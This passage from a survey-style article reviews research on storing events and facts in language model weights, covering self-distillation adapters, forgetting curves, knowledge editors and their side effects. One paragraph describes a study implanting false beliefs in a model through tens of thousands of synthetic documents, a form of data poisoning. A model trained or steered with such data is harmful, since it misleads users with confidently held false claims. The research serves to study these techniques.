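Here $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token, $M$ is the notes in the teacher's prompt, $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before token $i$. Training lowers the average of this loss over many questions and sampled answers.

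Suppose the student has written "She sold it in", and the next word can only be "Oban" or "Leith". The teacher gives "Oban" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.1. The divergence at that position is $0.9\ln 9 - 0.1\ln 9 \approx 1.76$. If training raises the student's probability to 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

The method is called on-policy because the student trains on answers it wrote itself. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to predict each next word of a prepared answer, so the model isn't trained to continue from its own words. On questions about the first session, self-distillation reached 61%, while training on answers written by the teacher reached 47% and sometimes left the model stuck repeating itself.

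The teacher also has to stay frozen. When Fang and colleagues used the latest student as the next teacher, errors built up from session to session, and accuracy over the first ten sessions was about 51% instead of 65%. Accuracy also fell, to 26% on the first session, when they trained a question writer to make harder questions by targeting the student's weak spots. The question writer kept producing one type of question.

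This training requires far more than one exposure per event. Each session takes 30 rounds of 60 sampled answers, or 1,800 answers. The users in the benchmark have at least 109 sessions each, so a single adapter needs at least 196,200 sampled answers.

### Accuracy on recent conversations

The main test used eight users from HaluMem, a benchmark of generated conversations with about a million tokens per user. Qwen3.5-9B answered each of 1,438 questions right after the session that first made that question answerable, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. Both adapters in the table were trained on the same questions, one by ordinary fine-tuning and one by self-distillation. The last column shows results for a system that checks the distilled adapter's answers against stored text. All figures are percentages.

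| Question type | Notes in prompt | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Self-distillation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 50.2 | 33.8 | 9.0 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| False premises | 69.7 | 58.6 | 53.3 | 76.0 | 66.1 |
| Updated facts | 18.1 | 26.6 | 3.2 | 29.8 | 35.1 |
| Multi-step | 16.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 24.1 | 36.7 |
| Application | 35.4 | 22.5 | 10.0 | 44.1 | 53.4 |
| Never recorded | 70.5 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 81.7 | 99.4 |
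| All | 51.9 | 47.8 | 36.9 | 59.9 | 66.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning mostly taught the model to decline to answer. More than half of its correct answers were refusals on questions about things the user had never mentioned, and it got only 9% of the basic facts right. Self-distillation beat retrieval for each of the eight users, by 7 to 18 points.

The distilled student did better than the base model with the extracted notes in its prompt. Fang and colleagues suggest that training on many paraphrases averages out errors in individual notes, and that the student doesn't have to find the right note among hundreds. They have not tested either explanation.

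The retrieval system was a fairly weak baseline. It used a small search model to fetch five notes per question and got only about 35% right, excluding the never-recorded questions. The base model scored 64.0% with the benchmark's own error-free notes in the prompt, so a text system with better notes and search might outperform the adapter.

The benefit of self-distillation also shrinks as models grow:

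| Model size | Self-distillation | Fine-tuning | Notes in prompt | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 57.4 | 15.9 | 48.0 | 45.6 |
| 9 billion | 59.9 | 36.9 | 51.9 | 47.8 |
| 27 billion | 62.6 | 58.3 | 61.4 | 47.4 |

At 27 billion weights, ordinary fine-tuning comes within about 4 points of self-distillation, and notes in the prompt within about 1.

On LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between fictional characters, self-distillation's lead over notes in the prompt almost disappeared (46.9% to 46.4%). Retrieval scored 31.3% and ordinary fine-tuning 16.9%. On LoCoMo's separate questions about time, which are closer to event recall than most of HaluMem, self-distillation scored 61.3%, notes in the prompt 61.7% and retrieval 40.2%. An adapter can therefore retain when things happened, at least when it is trained on a whole conversation at once and tested immediately afterward.

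### Forgetting with age

Fang and colleagues repeated the HaluMem questions every 20 sessions while the adapter kept learning from new conversations. Fewer questions were available at longer delays because many facts came up late in the conversations.

| Sessions since the question first applied | Questions | Self-distillation | Retrieval | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,438 | 59.9 | 47.8 | 66.1 |
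| 20 | 1,052 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 56.2 |
| 40 | 803 | 36.0 | 42.2 | 51.6 |
| 60 | 593 | 33.6 | 42.3 | 50.9 |
| 80 | 364 | 32.4 | 40.1 | 48.4 |
| 100 | 178 | 32.6 | 36.5 | 43.3 |

The adapter lost 21 points in the first 20 sessions and fell behind retrieval. Even the later scores overstate its recall, because they include questions about things never recorded, on which its accuracy stayed above 80%. If such questions kept their original share of 24%, the adapter answered about 16% of the other questions correctly after 80 sessions. After 100 sessions, it got none of the multi-step or application questions right.

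When the model had forgotten something, it usually made up an answer, so a user would get little warning that it had forgotten. Over 80 sessions, the share of wrong or invented answers rose from 33% to 55%, while the share of questions it left unanswered rose only from 7% to 13%.

In one test, rehearsing old questions during later training raised accuracy after 100 sessions from 27% to 32%, but made accuracy on updated facts much worse because it taught the model outdated answers again. This should matter less for events, since it stays true that Ruth Calder's sale took place in May whatever she does later, although the answer to where she was last seen does change.

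In a smaller test focused on changing facts, systems that stored memory in weights answered about 30% of questions on stable facts and 8% on changing ones. Systems that stored memory as text also did worse on changing facts, dropping from 66–69% to 31%. Sparse memory fine-tuning might slow the forgetting, but these experiments did not include it.

### Questions about things never recorded

When a search program finds no note about a boat's price, the model has a reason to say it doesn't know, but an adapter has no list of its contents to check. When the distilled adapter failed on unrecorded details, it gave specific salaries or body weights, and gave different ones when asked the same question again later. About a fifth of the answers counted as inventions were proper refusals that the judge had marked as wrong.

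The model learned to decline to answer only from the "unknown" training questions. In a separate comparison over questions of all ages, leaving the "unknown" questions out of training lowered accuracy on unrecorded details from 88.4% to 0.8%, and overall accuracy from 39.5% to 23.6%. This supports the explanation that Huet and colleagues' model always invented events because no training question taught it to decline.

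Training to decline did not carry over to every test. The distilled adapter scored only 10.6% on LoCoMo's unanswerable questions. Text systems scored even lower (3.4% with notes in the prompt and 4.7% with retrieval), so having the text available doesn't guarantee that a model will decline when the answer is missing.

*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) found a starker contrast. Deng invented 50 people and, for each one, trained an adapter for Qwen3-4B on a backstory of about 3,000 characters and a dozen question pairs. Deng then tested each adapter with six questions about details in the backstory and six about plausible details that were not in it.

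| Method | In the backstory (%) | Not in the backstory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, told to decline if it finds nothing relevant | 35.3 | 99.0 |
| Adapter | 73.7 | 8.7 |
| Adapter, told to decline if unsure | 70.7 | 53.3 |

The paper's introduction gives 56.3% instead of 73.7% for the adapter. Telling the model to decline when unsure lowered its recall by only three points and greatly reduced its fabrications, but retrieval still performed far better. The gap was even wider on Llama 3.1 8B.

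Deng also switched off each adapter's changes to some of the attention weights in layers 21 to 35. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 73.3% on things not in the backstory, but fell from 42.0% to 22.3% on things that were in it. Doing the same in lower layers had almost no effect. The weights that help the model recall a person's life therefore also lead it to invent parts of that life, which suggests that developers can't simply find and remove a separate source of inventions.

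### Checking answers against stored text

Fang and colleagues' combined system pairs the adapter with a store of text notes. The adapter answers first. The system then searches the store with both the question and the adapter's answer, in separate searches, and a classifier checks whether the retrieved notes support the answer. The system keeps the answer if they do; otherwise, the base model, without the adapter, writes a new one from the notes.

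This raised accuracy on recent questions to 66.1% and helped on questions of every age. But the system relied mostly on the text store, keeping only 38% of the adapter's answers and rewriting the others. Accuracy on questions with false premises fell from 76.0% to 66.1%.

Always choosing the better of adapter and retrieval for each question would give 69.3%. Attempts to predict the better one from the question or the model's confidence gained at most about one point, whereas the classifier succeeds because it checks the answer itself.

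Combining the adapter with retrieval removes much of the reason for writing to weights, since the system still has to store the text and search it. Writing the adapter also takes a lot of computation. Preparing its training data took 57 million more input tokens and 30 million more output tokens than the retrieval system needed, not counting the distillation itself. The adapter used about a fifth as many input tokens per question as retrieval, but answering took about the same GPU time (1.0 hours in total, compared with 0.9 for retrieval).

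Fang and colleagues estimate that after about 600 questions, the adapter has used fewer total tokens than putting all the notes in the prompt, but that it takes something like 100,000 questions to use fewer than retrieval. They conclude that weights suit knowledge that thousands of users share. Few users need to know about the sale of one boat in Oban, so weights suit it poorly.

### Why other studies were less favourable

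Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, conclude that adapters work best as a supplement to text. They trained adapters on long documents and tested them on two sets of questions, NarrativeQA and QuALITY. NarrativeQA scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and QuALITY scores are the percentage of correct answers. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | NarrativeQA | QuALITY |
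|---|---|---|
| No access to the document | 16.4 | 26.1 |
| One adapter | 25.8 | 44.1 |
| Retrieval | 31.2 | 64.5 |
| Whole document in prompt | 35.2 | 72.9 |
| Three merged adapters and whole document in prompt | 37.2 | 76.3 |

Fang and colleagues attribute such results to ordinary fine-tuning, and their comparison on identical data supports this. But Back and colleagues also tested an earlier distillation method, which trains an adapter to imitate a model that has the document in its prompt. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 28.7 on NarrativeQA, slightly above the ordinary adapter, but only 33.7 on QuALITY, well below it. Distillation alone is therefore not enough. The student may also need to write its own answers, or the two tests may measure different things.

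A single story fits into a model's context window, so methods that rely on the prompt lose nothing, but they have to drop or compress some of a million-token conversation. Answering questions about a story often means connecting distant passages, while many HaluMem questions ask for one detail. The HaluMem training questions also used the same prompt template as the test questions.

Deng's results came from a small model and little data. Ordinary fine-tuning also did worst on a model with 4 billion weights in the tests by Fang and colleagues, at 15.9%. A dozen question pairs per person gave each of Deng's adapters far less practice than 1,800 sampled answers per session. The adapters almost never declined to answer, which resembles what happened when Fang and colleagues left out the "unknown" questions. The less favourable studies therefore show what simple training achieves, while the HaluMem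 result shows what more intensive training achieves soon after writing. The forgetting curve is a reason not to extend that result to older memories.

Back and colleagues also found that training on generated questions and answers works better than training on raw text. On questions about recent research papers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.9 after training on the questions and answers, compared with 3.2 after training on the raw text. They also tried dividing knowledge among many small adapters. This beat one large adapter of the same total size when the best adapter was always chosen for each question, but it could do worse than a single adapter when a realistic search made the choice. WISE-Retrieve had a similar problem and often picked the wrong side memory.

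### Agents that write their own training questions

*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced TMEM, which writes memories during a conversation and needs much less training. When the prompt reaches a set length, the agent turns the text into question-and-answer pairs, trains an adapter on them for five passes, and clears the prompt.

The adapter's correction to a weight matrix is $BA$. TMEM fixes $A$ in advance from the singular value decomposition of the original matrix and trains only $B$:

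$$A = \Sigma_r V_r^T, \qquad B = 0 \text{ at the start}$$

The rows of $V_r^T$ are the input directions that the original matrix amplifies most, and $\Sigma_r$ holds their singular values. The adapter therefore has useful directions from the start and doesn't have to learn them in its few training steps. On LongMemEval-S, a test of memory for long chat histories, this choice raised the F1 score from 38.5 with a random $A$ to 41.2 (out of 100).

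REVIVE instead keeps edits out of those dominant directions, because changing them ruined models over thousands of edits. TMEM may avoid that damage because it confines its changes to a tiny adapter in the last four layers and uses them for one conversation or task.

With Qwen3-4B, TMEM compared with other forms of memory as follows:

| Method | LoCoMo, F1 | LongMemEval-S, F1 | Seconds per LongMemEval-S conversation |
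|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries in prompt | 20.7 | 36.5 | 5.1 |
| Retrieval | 25.7 | 29.2 | 15.3 |
| TMEM | 25.7 | 41.2 | 6.6 |

TMEM's lead on LongMemEval-S depended on training on question pairs. Training on the raw conversation instead gave an F1 of only 10.4, and training on summaries gave 35.4. Ren and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the agent when its later answers were right, which also teaches it to write more useful questions. This added about 5 points on each benchmark.

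TMEM shows that writing events into weights doesn't have to take thousands of samples per session. But only about a quarter of its answers on LongMemEval-S matched the correct answer exactly, and the experiments don't test whether memories last across many conversations. Training on experience can also teach skills. In *PEAM*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026) used adapters to give a Minecraft agent skills such as crafting, but they didn't test what it remembered about particular occasions.

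### Background stories and synthetic documents

Training can also help a model reason with new information, which formula-based editors do poorly. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) presents each new fact in a short story that explains how it came about. If the new fact is that Robert Sterling has become chief executive of McDonald's, the model has to answer questions such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?", which combine the new fact with something it already knows. A student model learns, without seeing the story, to match the answers of a teacher model that has the story in its prompt.

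The test used Qwen3-32B and realistic changes, such as new officials and new company headquarters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model responds directly and when it first reasons step by step.

| Method | New fact, direct | New fact, after reasoning | Several new facts combined, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 96.5 | 17.5 | 20.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100 | 96.5 | 37.5 |
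| Distillation, simple questions | 100 | 98.2 | 84.4 |
| Distillation, multi-step questions | – | 98.2 | 99.0 |

AlphaEdit's edits mostly failed when the model reasoned before answering, as many current models do. Replacing the stories with bare statements also made the trained models worse. Gao and colleagues found that the teacher often treated a bare statement as something it had to accept for the sake of the question, and the student learned to do the same.

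A model trained only on final answers often reverted to its earlier knowledge while reasoning if a new fact, such as Swedish being the official language of Japan, contradicted general knowledge. Adding the teacher's reasoning to the training data raised accuracy on multi-step questions from 43.6% to 83.0%. Performance held up fairly well over five successive batches of updates, though accuracy on earlier batches declined gradually.

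Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use many more documents. They start with a description of a world in which a claim is true. A language model then writes 40,000 varied documents set in that world, including news articles and textbook passages, which they mix with 40,000 ordinary web pages for training. They also put a special marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without the web pages and the marker, the trained model brings up the claim in unrelated conversations.

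Researchers used document training to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, and compared this method with AlphaEdit and persuasive prompts. A model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F used that temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. Trained models mostly maintained their claims when another model argued against them, while prompted models often abandoned theirs. AlphaEdit tended to implant one aspect of a claim without the rest. Document training was less reliable for claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

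Some of the claims were about events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. The results for events after the model's original training data ended are hard to interpret because Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events. The false versions, in which those events didn't happen, already seemed plausible to the model before the added training. Events from before the data ended are better evidence because the added training had to override what the model knew. But at 40,000 documents per event, a thousand events would need 40 million documents.

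### Events or lasting facts

Several of these papers mention episodic memory, but most of their questions are about lasting facts or the contents of a document. A person's employer or city stays the same for a while and comes up repeatedly, so a model has many chances to learn it and doesn't need to distinguish one occasion from another. The table groups the main tests by what their questions are about.

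| Source | What the questions ask about | Relevance to event recall |
|---|---|---|
| Huet and colleagues | Dated events, from many different cues | Direct, but with simple training |
| Fang and colleagues, HaluMem | Mostly a user's attributes, preferences and changes in them | Partial |
| Fang and colleagues, LoCoMo | Conversations, including when things happened | Closer, but without long-term retention |
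| Ren and colleagues | Past conversations, including dates | Closer, but within one history |
| Deng | Details of a person's life, including whether something happened | Partial |
| Back and colleagues | Stories, articles and research papers | Weak |
| Gao and colleagues | New office holders and similar changes | Weak, since the questions concern the result of the change |
| Slocum and colleagues | Consequences of a claim, sometimes an event | Weak for recall by date, place or person |

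Huet and colleagues have the most suitable questions and Fang and colleagues have the stronger training method, but neither group tested the two together. A combined test would need training questions with several right answers and questions about dates on which nothing happened. It would then need to repeat the questions after adding hundreds more events involving the same people and places.

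## Effects on the model's other knowledge

Writing an event into a model should change some of its other answers. If the event is Ruth Calder selling her boat to Davit Lomidze, the model should now name him as the owner but give the same birthplace for her as before. An edit can therefore fail by leaving an outdated answer in place or by changing an answer that was still right. Most editing methods make both errors, and the usual locality tests miss much of the damage because they rarely include questions about the facts most at risk.

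### Consequences that don't follow

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the further changes that an edit implies its ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains several thousand edits and tests facts within two steps of each one. One edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Criterion | Question after the edit | What should happen |
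|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | The answer becomes Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession becomes a right answer |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe becomes a right answer |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe becomes a right answer |
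| Preservation | Which other siblings does Prince have? | Tyka Nelson remains a right answer |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The answer stays the same |

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, counting only edits that had succeeded and questions the model could answer beforehand. Even so, average scores were only 38% to 66%. Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked best.

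ROME edits to GPT-J passed 53.8% of the logical generalization tests for randomly chosen facts but only 5.5% for popular subjects, which have more interdependent facts. In a sample of ROME's failures on three models, the model gave the old answer in only 20% to 27% of cases. In the rest, it gave a new wrong answer or an evasive one such as "a mystery", so the edit had changed the model's answer about the related fact without correcting it.

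Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, tested edited models on questions that chain two to four facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of such questions correctly. After MEMIT edits, it could state 96% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of the questions that depended on them. With ROME, the figures were 88% and 7.4%. Reasoning step by step raised the scores on dependent questions to 11.8% for MEMIT and 19.9% for ROME, still far below the unedited model.

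### Facts a model can state but not use

The best recent methods do much better on these tests. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found that earlier averages had mixed easy and hard questions. Suppose an edit makes a woman called Lena Hart a citizen of Japan. A question that leads to Lena Hart and then asks for her citizenship is easy, because the answer is "Japan", the word the model was trained to produce. A question that asks for the head of state of her country of citizenship is harder, because the model has to use Japan to reach something it already knew. Fine-tuned models correctly answered more than 80% of the questions that ended in the new fact, but only about 30% of those that used it as a step.

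The table shows Shi's results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. CaKE is an editor that trains on practice questions written by another language model, and LEGIBLE is Shi's method. The last two columns include only facts that the model knew before the edit.

| Method | New fact as an intermediate step | Mixed two-step questions | Kept: same relation, other subjects | Kept: unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
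| Unedited model, original facts | 54 | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 71 | 42 | 83 |
| CaKE | 27 | 75 | 39 | 82 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | 19 | 98 | 99 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 83 | 66 | 92 |

Shi explains the weak results of fine-tuning by looking at the hidden state at the end of the phrase "the country Lena Hart is a citizen of". From the middle layers onward, the model uses this hidden state to find the head of state. Fine-tuning mostly changes the model's final output, so in those layers the hidden state still resembles the one for the old country. When Shi replaced it with the model's own representation of the new country, fine-tuned and other baseline models improved from 21–28% to about 54% on one form of the questions. The models could therefore find the head of state once they had the right input.

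LEGIBLE trains for this directly. Let $h$ be the edited model's hidden state at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and $e$ the original model's hidden state in the same layer when it reads "This is about Japan". Besides the ordinary training loss, the method minimizes the squared relative distance between the two:

$$\left(\frac{\|h - e\|}{\|e\|}\right)^2$$

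A similar term keeps the descriptions of three other people's citizenship unchanged. LEGIBLE also helped when Shi wrote 20 facts at once linking invented people to real things, such as the places where they worked. With LEGIBLE, Llama 3 8B answered 49% of two-step questions correctly, compared with 17% after fine-tuning and 67% when the question named the real thing.

AlphaEdit scores low on mixed questions for a different reason: its edits depend on the subject's name. When questions implied the edited subject without naming it, three models edited with AlphaEdit got 2% to 12% right. People often refer to each other this way when they talk about events, as in "Where does the woman who sold Davit Lomidze his boat live now?"

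Shi disagrees with Gao and colleagues about the underlying problem. Gao and colleagues hold that a model learns to use a new fact by practising multi-step reasoning with it, while Shi holds that the reasoning already works and the fact is in the wrong form. On MQuAKE's false facts, Gao and colleagues' method reached 89.0% when Qwen3-32B answered directly. Shi's version of this training reached only 34% to 38% on questions that used the new fact as a step, but it used about five practice questions per edit, no background stories and much smaller models. The experiments differ too much to show which explanation is right.

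These results are also at the high end of the range. On RippleEdits, *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) measured scores of 14% to 17% for ROME, AlphaEdit and WISE on Qwen2.5-7B, and 43.8% for retrieval. Scores are lower still when the new facts are given as running text, as they are in reports of events. *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) tested seven methods on a running-text version of MQuAKE, and none scored above 11% on composition with Qwen2.5 or Qwen3.

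High scores on MQuAKE-T, the part of the benchmark with real changes, may partly reflect what the model knew before editing. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B answered 60.8% of the test's two-step questions correctly before any edit, probably because its training data included the changes.

### What an edit damages

Side effects are hard to trace in an ordinary language model because nobody has a full list of the facts it has learned. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models from scratch on invented facts. They used 200 entities and 50 relations, each with five interchangeable names, and wrote every fact as three tokens: subject, relation and object. In one set of facts, connections were spread evenly across the entities. In the other, a few entities had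 very many connections, as famous people and large countries do.

The models learned roughly 99% of the facts. Takahashi and colleagues then used ROME to change the object of a fact and checked the remaining facts.

| Connections | Layers | Edit succeeded | Facts kept: same subject | Facts kept: same relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 | 98 | 57 | 100 |
| Even | 12 | 99 | 40 | 100 |
| Even | 24 | 100 | 36 | 99 |
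| Uneven | 6 | 100 | 48 | 100 |
| Uneven | 12 | 99 | 25 | 100 |
| Uneven | 24 | 95 | 17 | 100 |

Nearly all the damage fell on other facts about the same subject. The key-value picture predicts this, because those facts share the key that ROME edits. The weight change also shifted the layer's output more for facts with the same subject than for facts with the same relation. But this difference was smallest (5.9 against 4.7) in the 24-layer model with uneven connections, which lost the most knowledge, so the size of the shift doesn't fully explain the damage.

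Takahashi and colleagues looked for properties that predict which edits do harm. With uneven connections, the number of connections a subject had was strongly correlated with the loss in overall accuracy (0.82 to 0.94), partly because an edit to a subject with more facts can damage more of them. With even connections, the correlation was only about 0.3. Edits that moved the subject's hidden state further also tended to do more damage, except in the 24-layer model with uneven connections, where this correlation vanished.

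The facts about the edited subject that changed had relations more similar to the edited relation than the facts that did not change. In the six-layer model with uneven connections, average similarity was 0.45 for changed facts and 0.37 for the rest. Changed facts also tended to have objects in crowded regions of the model's vector space, where a small shift can turn one answer into another, but this difference was slight, and one of the six models showed the reverse.

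A final measure, called distortion, divides the movement of a fact's final hidden state by the movement of its subject's hidden state. It was higher for changed facts in every model. However, computing it requires the edited model, and a large movement of the final state is nearly the same thing as damage, so it is of little use for predicting which facts are at risk.

Nearly all facts with the same relation survived, perhaps partly because the setup was artificial. Every name was a single token that resembled no other, whereas real names often overlap, like "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16".

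### Neighbouring facts and conflicting edits

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of failure together in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They applied five editors to GPT-J on RippleEdits. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did so, but the model lost 64.7% of the facts it should have kept. With AlphaEdit, these figures were 66.8% and 71.2%.

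That loss seems to contradict Shi's finding that AlphaEdit keeps 98% of neighbouring facts, but the models and the tested facts both differ. Shi tested the same relation for other subjects, while RippleEdits tests other properties of the edited subject, such as a footballer's nationality after an edit changes the player's team. Given the results of Takahashi and colleagues, the choice of facts probably explains much of the gap.

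Huang and colleagues found that losses grew as the key of a kept fact got closer to the edited key, and were highest where many kept facts lay close together. Some algebra shows why close keys are hard to protect. Suppose both keys have length 1 and a cosine similarity of $c$. The kept key is then $k_n = c\,k_* + e$, where $e$ is at right angles to the edited key $k_*$ and has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. If the edit has to shift the output for $k_*$ by $r$, the output for the kept key shifts by

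$$\Delta k_n = c\,r + \Delta e$$

To leave the kept fact alone, the update must map $e$ to $-c\,r$. At a similarity of 0.5, it must act on the direction of $e$ about 0.6 times as strongly as on the edited key. At 0.99, it must act 7 times as strongly, which is likely to disturb other facts that use the same direction.

Facts can also conflict when all of them should change. Propagation was better when facts had moderately similar keys, but worse when the keys were very similar and the facts needed different new values. These are correlations, because Huang and colleagues observed naturally occurring facts and did not vary the similarity themselves. Their editor computes the new values of related facts together and does not apply an edit if those values fail to produce the right answers. This improved propagation and preservation by at least 7%.

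Edits can also contradict each other. Zhong and colleagues revised their main set of 3,000 questions in 2024 because edits for different questions conflicted, which matters when an editor writes all the edits into one model. Reports of events will also contain contradictions, such as two witnesses giving different dates for a sale.

Editing one fact can damage a model's knowledge of others that have no visible link to it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *The Missing Piece in Model Editing*, edited facts from a sample of about 10,000 Wikidata triples and recorded which other facts changed by more than two standard deviations above the average. They built a network by linking each edited fact to the facts it had disturbed. Edits did more damage to facts that were close together in this network than to facts that were close in Wikidata. Testing only related topics would therefore miss some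 of the worst effects.

### Leakage from new text

Training on a text can also make a model use the text's words where they don't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models on 1,320 short texts, one per experiment. Each text led up to one of twelve keywords (colours, places, jobs or foods). After training on an invented passage that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

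They call this priming, and measure it as the average factor by which the keyword's probability rises across other prompts $X_j$ on the same theme:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_j\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid X_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid X_j)}\right]$$

If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of the sand typically is" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, it has increased by a factor of 100. The model would still usually name another colour, so a test that checks only the top answer would miss the change. For the same reason, a high score doesn't always mean many wrong answers.

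The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its own text before training. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 caused priming, and more predictable ones caused very little. The pattern held across all three model families, and it appeared after only three exposures to a text, even with 20 training steps between them. When Sun and colleagues put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, the link between surprise and priming was much weaker. They could not explain the mechanism. In PaLM 2, priming grew with memorization of the text, but in Llama and Gemma it did not.

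Two remedies reduced priming and left the model's memory of the text largely intact. The first is to rewrite the text so that it introduces the surprising idea in stages, which makes the keyword more predictable by the time it appears. On the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other models. The second is to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes, which reduced priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%. The merging procedure in WISE does the reverse and discards the smallest changes.

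Reports of private events consist largely of surprising words. In a report about a boat sale, for example, nothing before "Oban" makes that town likely, so training on the report could lead a model to place other sales there. Rewriting the report to mention the west coast of Scotland and its ferries first could make "Oban" easier to predict. This would help less with a date, since no background makes 9 May more likely than 10 May.

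### How locality scores miss damage

Locality tests often check too few facts. If 100 randomly chosen facts all survive an edit, the true rate of damage could still be 3%, because a test of that size would miss such damage about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). In a model that could recall a million facts before the edit, a 3% rate would mean 30,000 wrong answers.

Random questions are also unlikely to detect the damage. Suppose an edit destroys ten other facts about its subject. A random question about one of the million facts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting one of them. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are closer to the edit, but they test other subjects with the same relation, and Takahashi and colleagues found in their experiments that ROME did almost no harm there. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* points out that neither CounterFact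 nor ZsRE can show whether other facts about the same subject survive. RippleEdits can, but it leaves out distant facts. For example, Cohen and colleagues note that changing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, but their benchmark doesn't check this.

A low score before the edit also hides damage. If a model gets 20 of 100 locality questions right and an edit replaces 40 of its wrong answers with different wrong answers, its score stays at 20. Researchers can avoid this by testing only questions the model answered correctly before the edit, or by reporting the unedited score. Gao and colleagues reported the unedited score for Qwen3-32B, which was 96.5% on neighbouring facts. With direct answers, the model scored 76.1% after AlphaEdit and 52.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

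Scoring rules can also hide side effects. RippleEdits scores only successful edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that this left between 18 and 99 of 100 edits, depending on the model and method, so the averages describe different sets of facts. The preservation test, which comes closest to measuring whether adding a new event preserves knowledge of earlier ones, accepts an answer that names any one of the earlier objects, so a model that can still name one of Prince's siblings but not the others would pass.

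### Which background facts an event should change

Two invented events show what a fuller test would have to cover. In one, Ruth Calder, who chairs a rowing club in Oban, dies on 4 October 2025. In the other, Ana Duarte defeats President Luis Prado in an election on 3 November 2024 and takes office on 1 January 2025.

| | Death of Ruth Calder | Election of Ana Duarte |
|---|---|---|
| Should change | Whether she is alive; whether her husband is a widower; whether she chairs the club | Who is president-elect; from 1 January, who is president, who commands the army and who is married to the president |
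| Should stay | Her birthplace and children; the boat sale in 2023; who chaired the club in 2024 | Duarte's birthplace; the country's capital; who was president in 2023; who leads neighbouring countries |
| Unknown from the event alone | Who will chair the club next; who inherits her house | Who will join the cabinet |

After Calder's death, most of the facts to keep are about her, and ROME damages those facts most. Several of the facts to change are about other subjects, so the editor would need further edits for the club and for her husband. The right answer to "Who chairs the Oban rowing club?" also becomes "unknown" until the club picks a successor.

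Editing in the election result puts different facts at risk, such as who leads neighbouring countries. These facts share a relation with the edited one, and in Shi's experiments on three models, fine-tuning preserved only 26% to 42% of such facts. Prado also remains president for almost two months after losing, which a triple such as (country, president, Ana Duarte) cannot express. MQuAKE-T would not reveal the resulting error, because it treats a change as the replacement of one fact by another, without dates, as *HyperPatch* (2026) notes.

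Most private events have far fewer consequences than a death or an election. The boat sale changes who owns one boat and little else, so the model's other knowledge about Ruth Calder, Davit Lomidze and Oban should stay the same. When a model stores thousands of such events, damage to the facts it already stores is therefore likely to matter more than failures to update the consequences of each event. The facts that most need testing are the other events involving the same people and places.

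## Effects on reasoning and behaviour

Writing facts into a model's weights can also damage unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, summarizing and programming. Older editors often destroy these abilities within 100 single edits. Newer ones preserve benchmark scores through many more edits, but the benchmarks miss some of the damage. Researchers have also found changes in bias and safety after editing, though their experiments used short facts rather than records of events.

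### Early evidence of lost abilities

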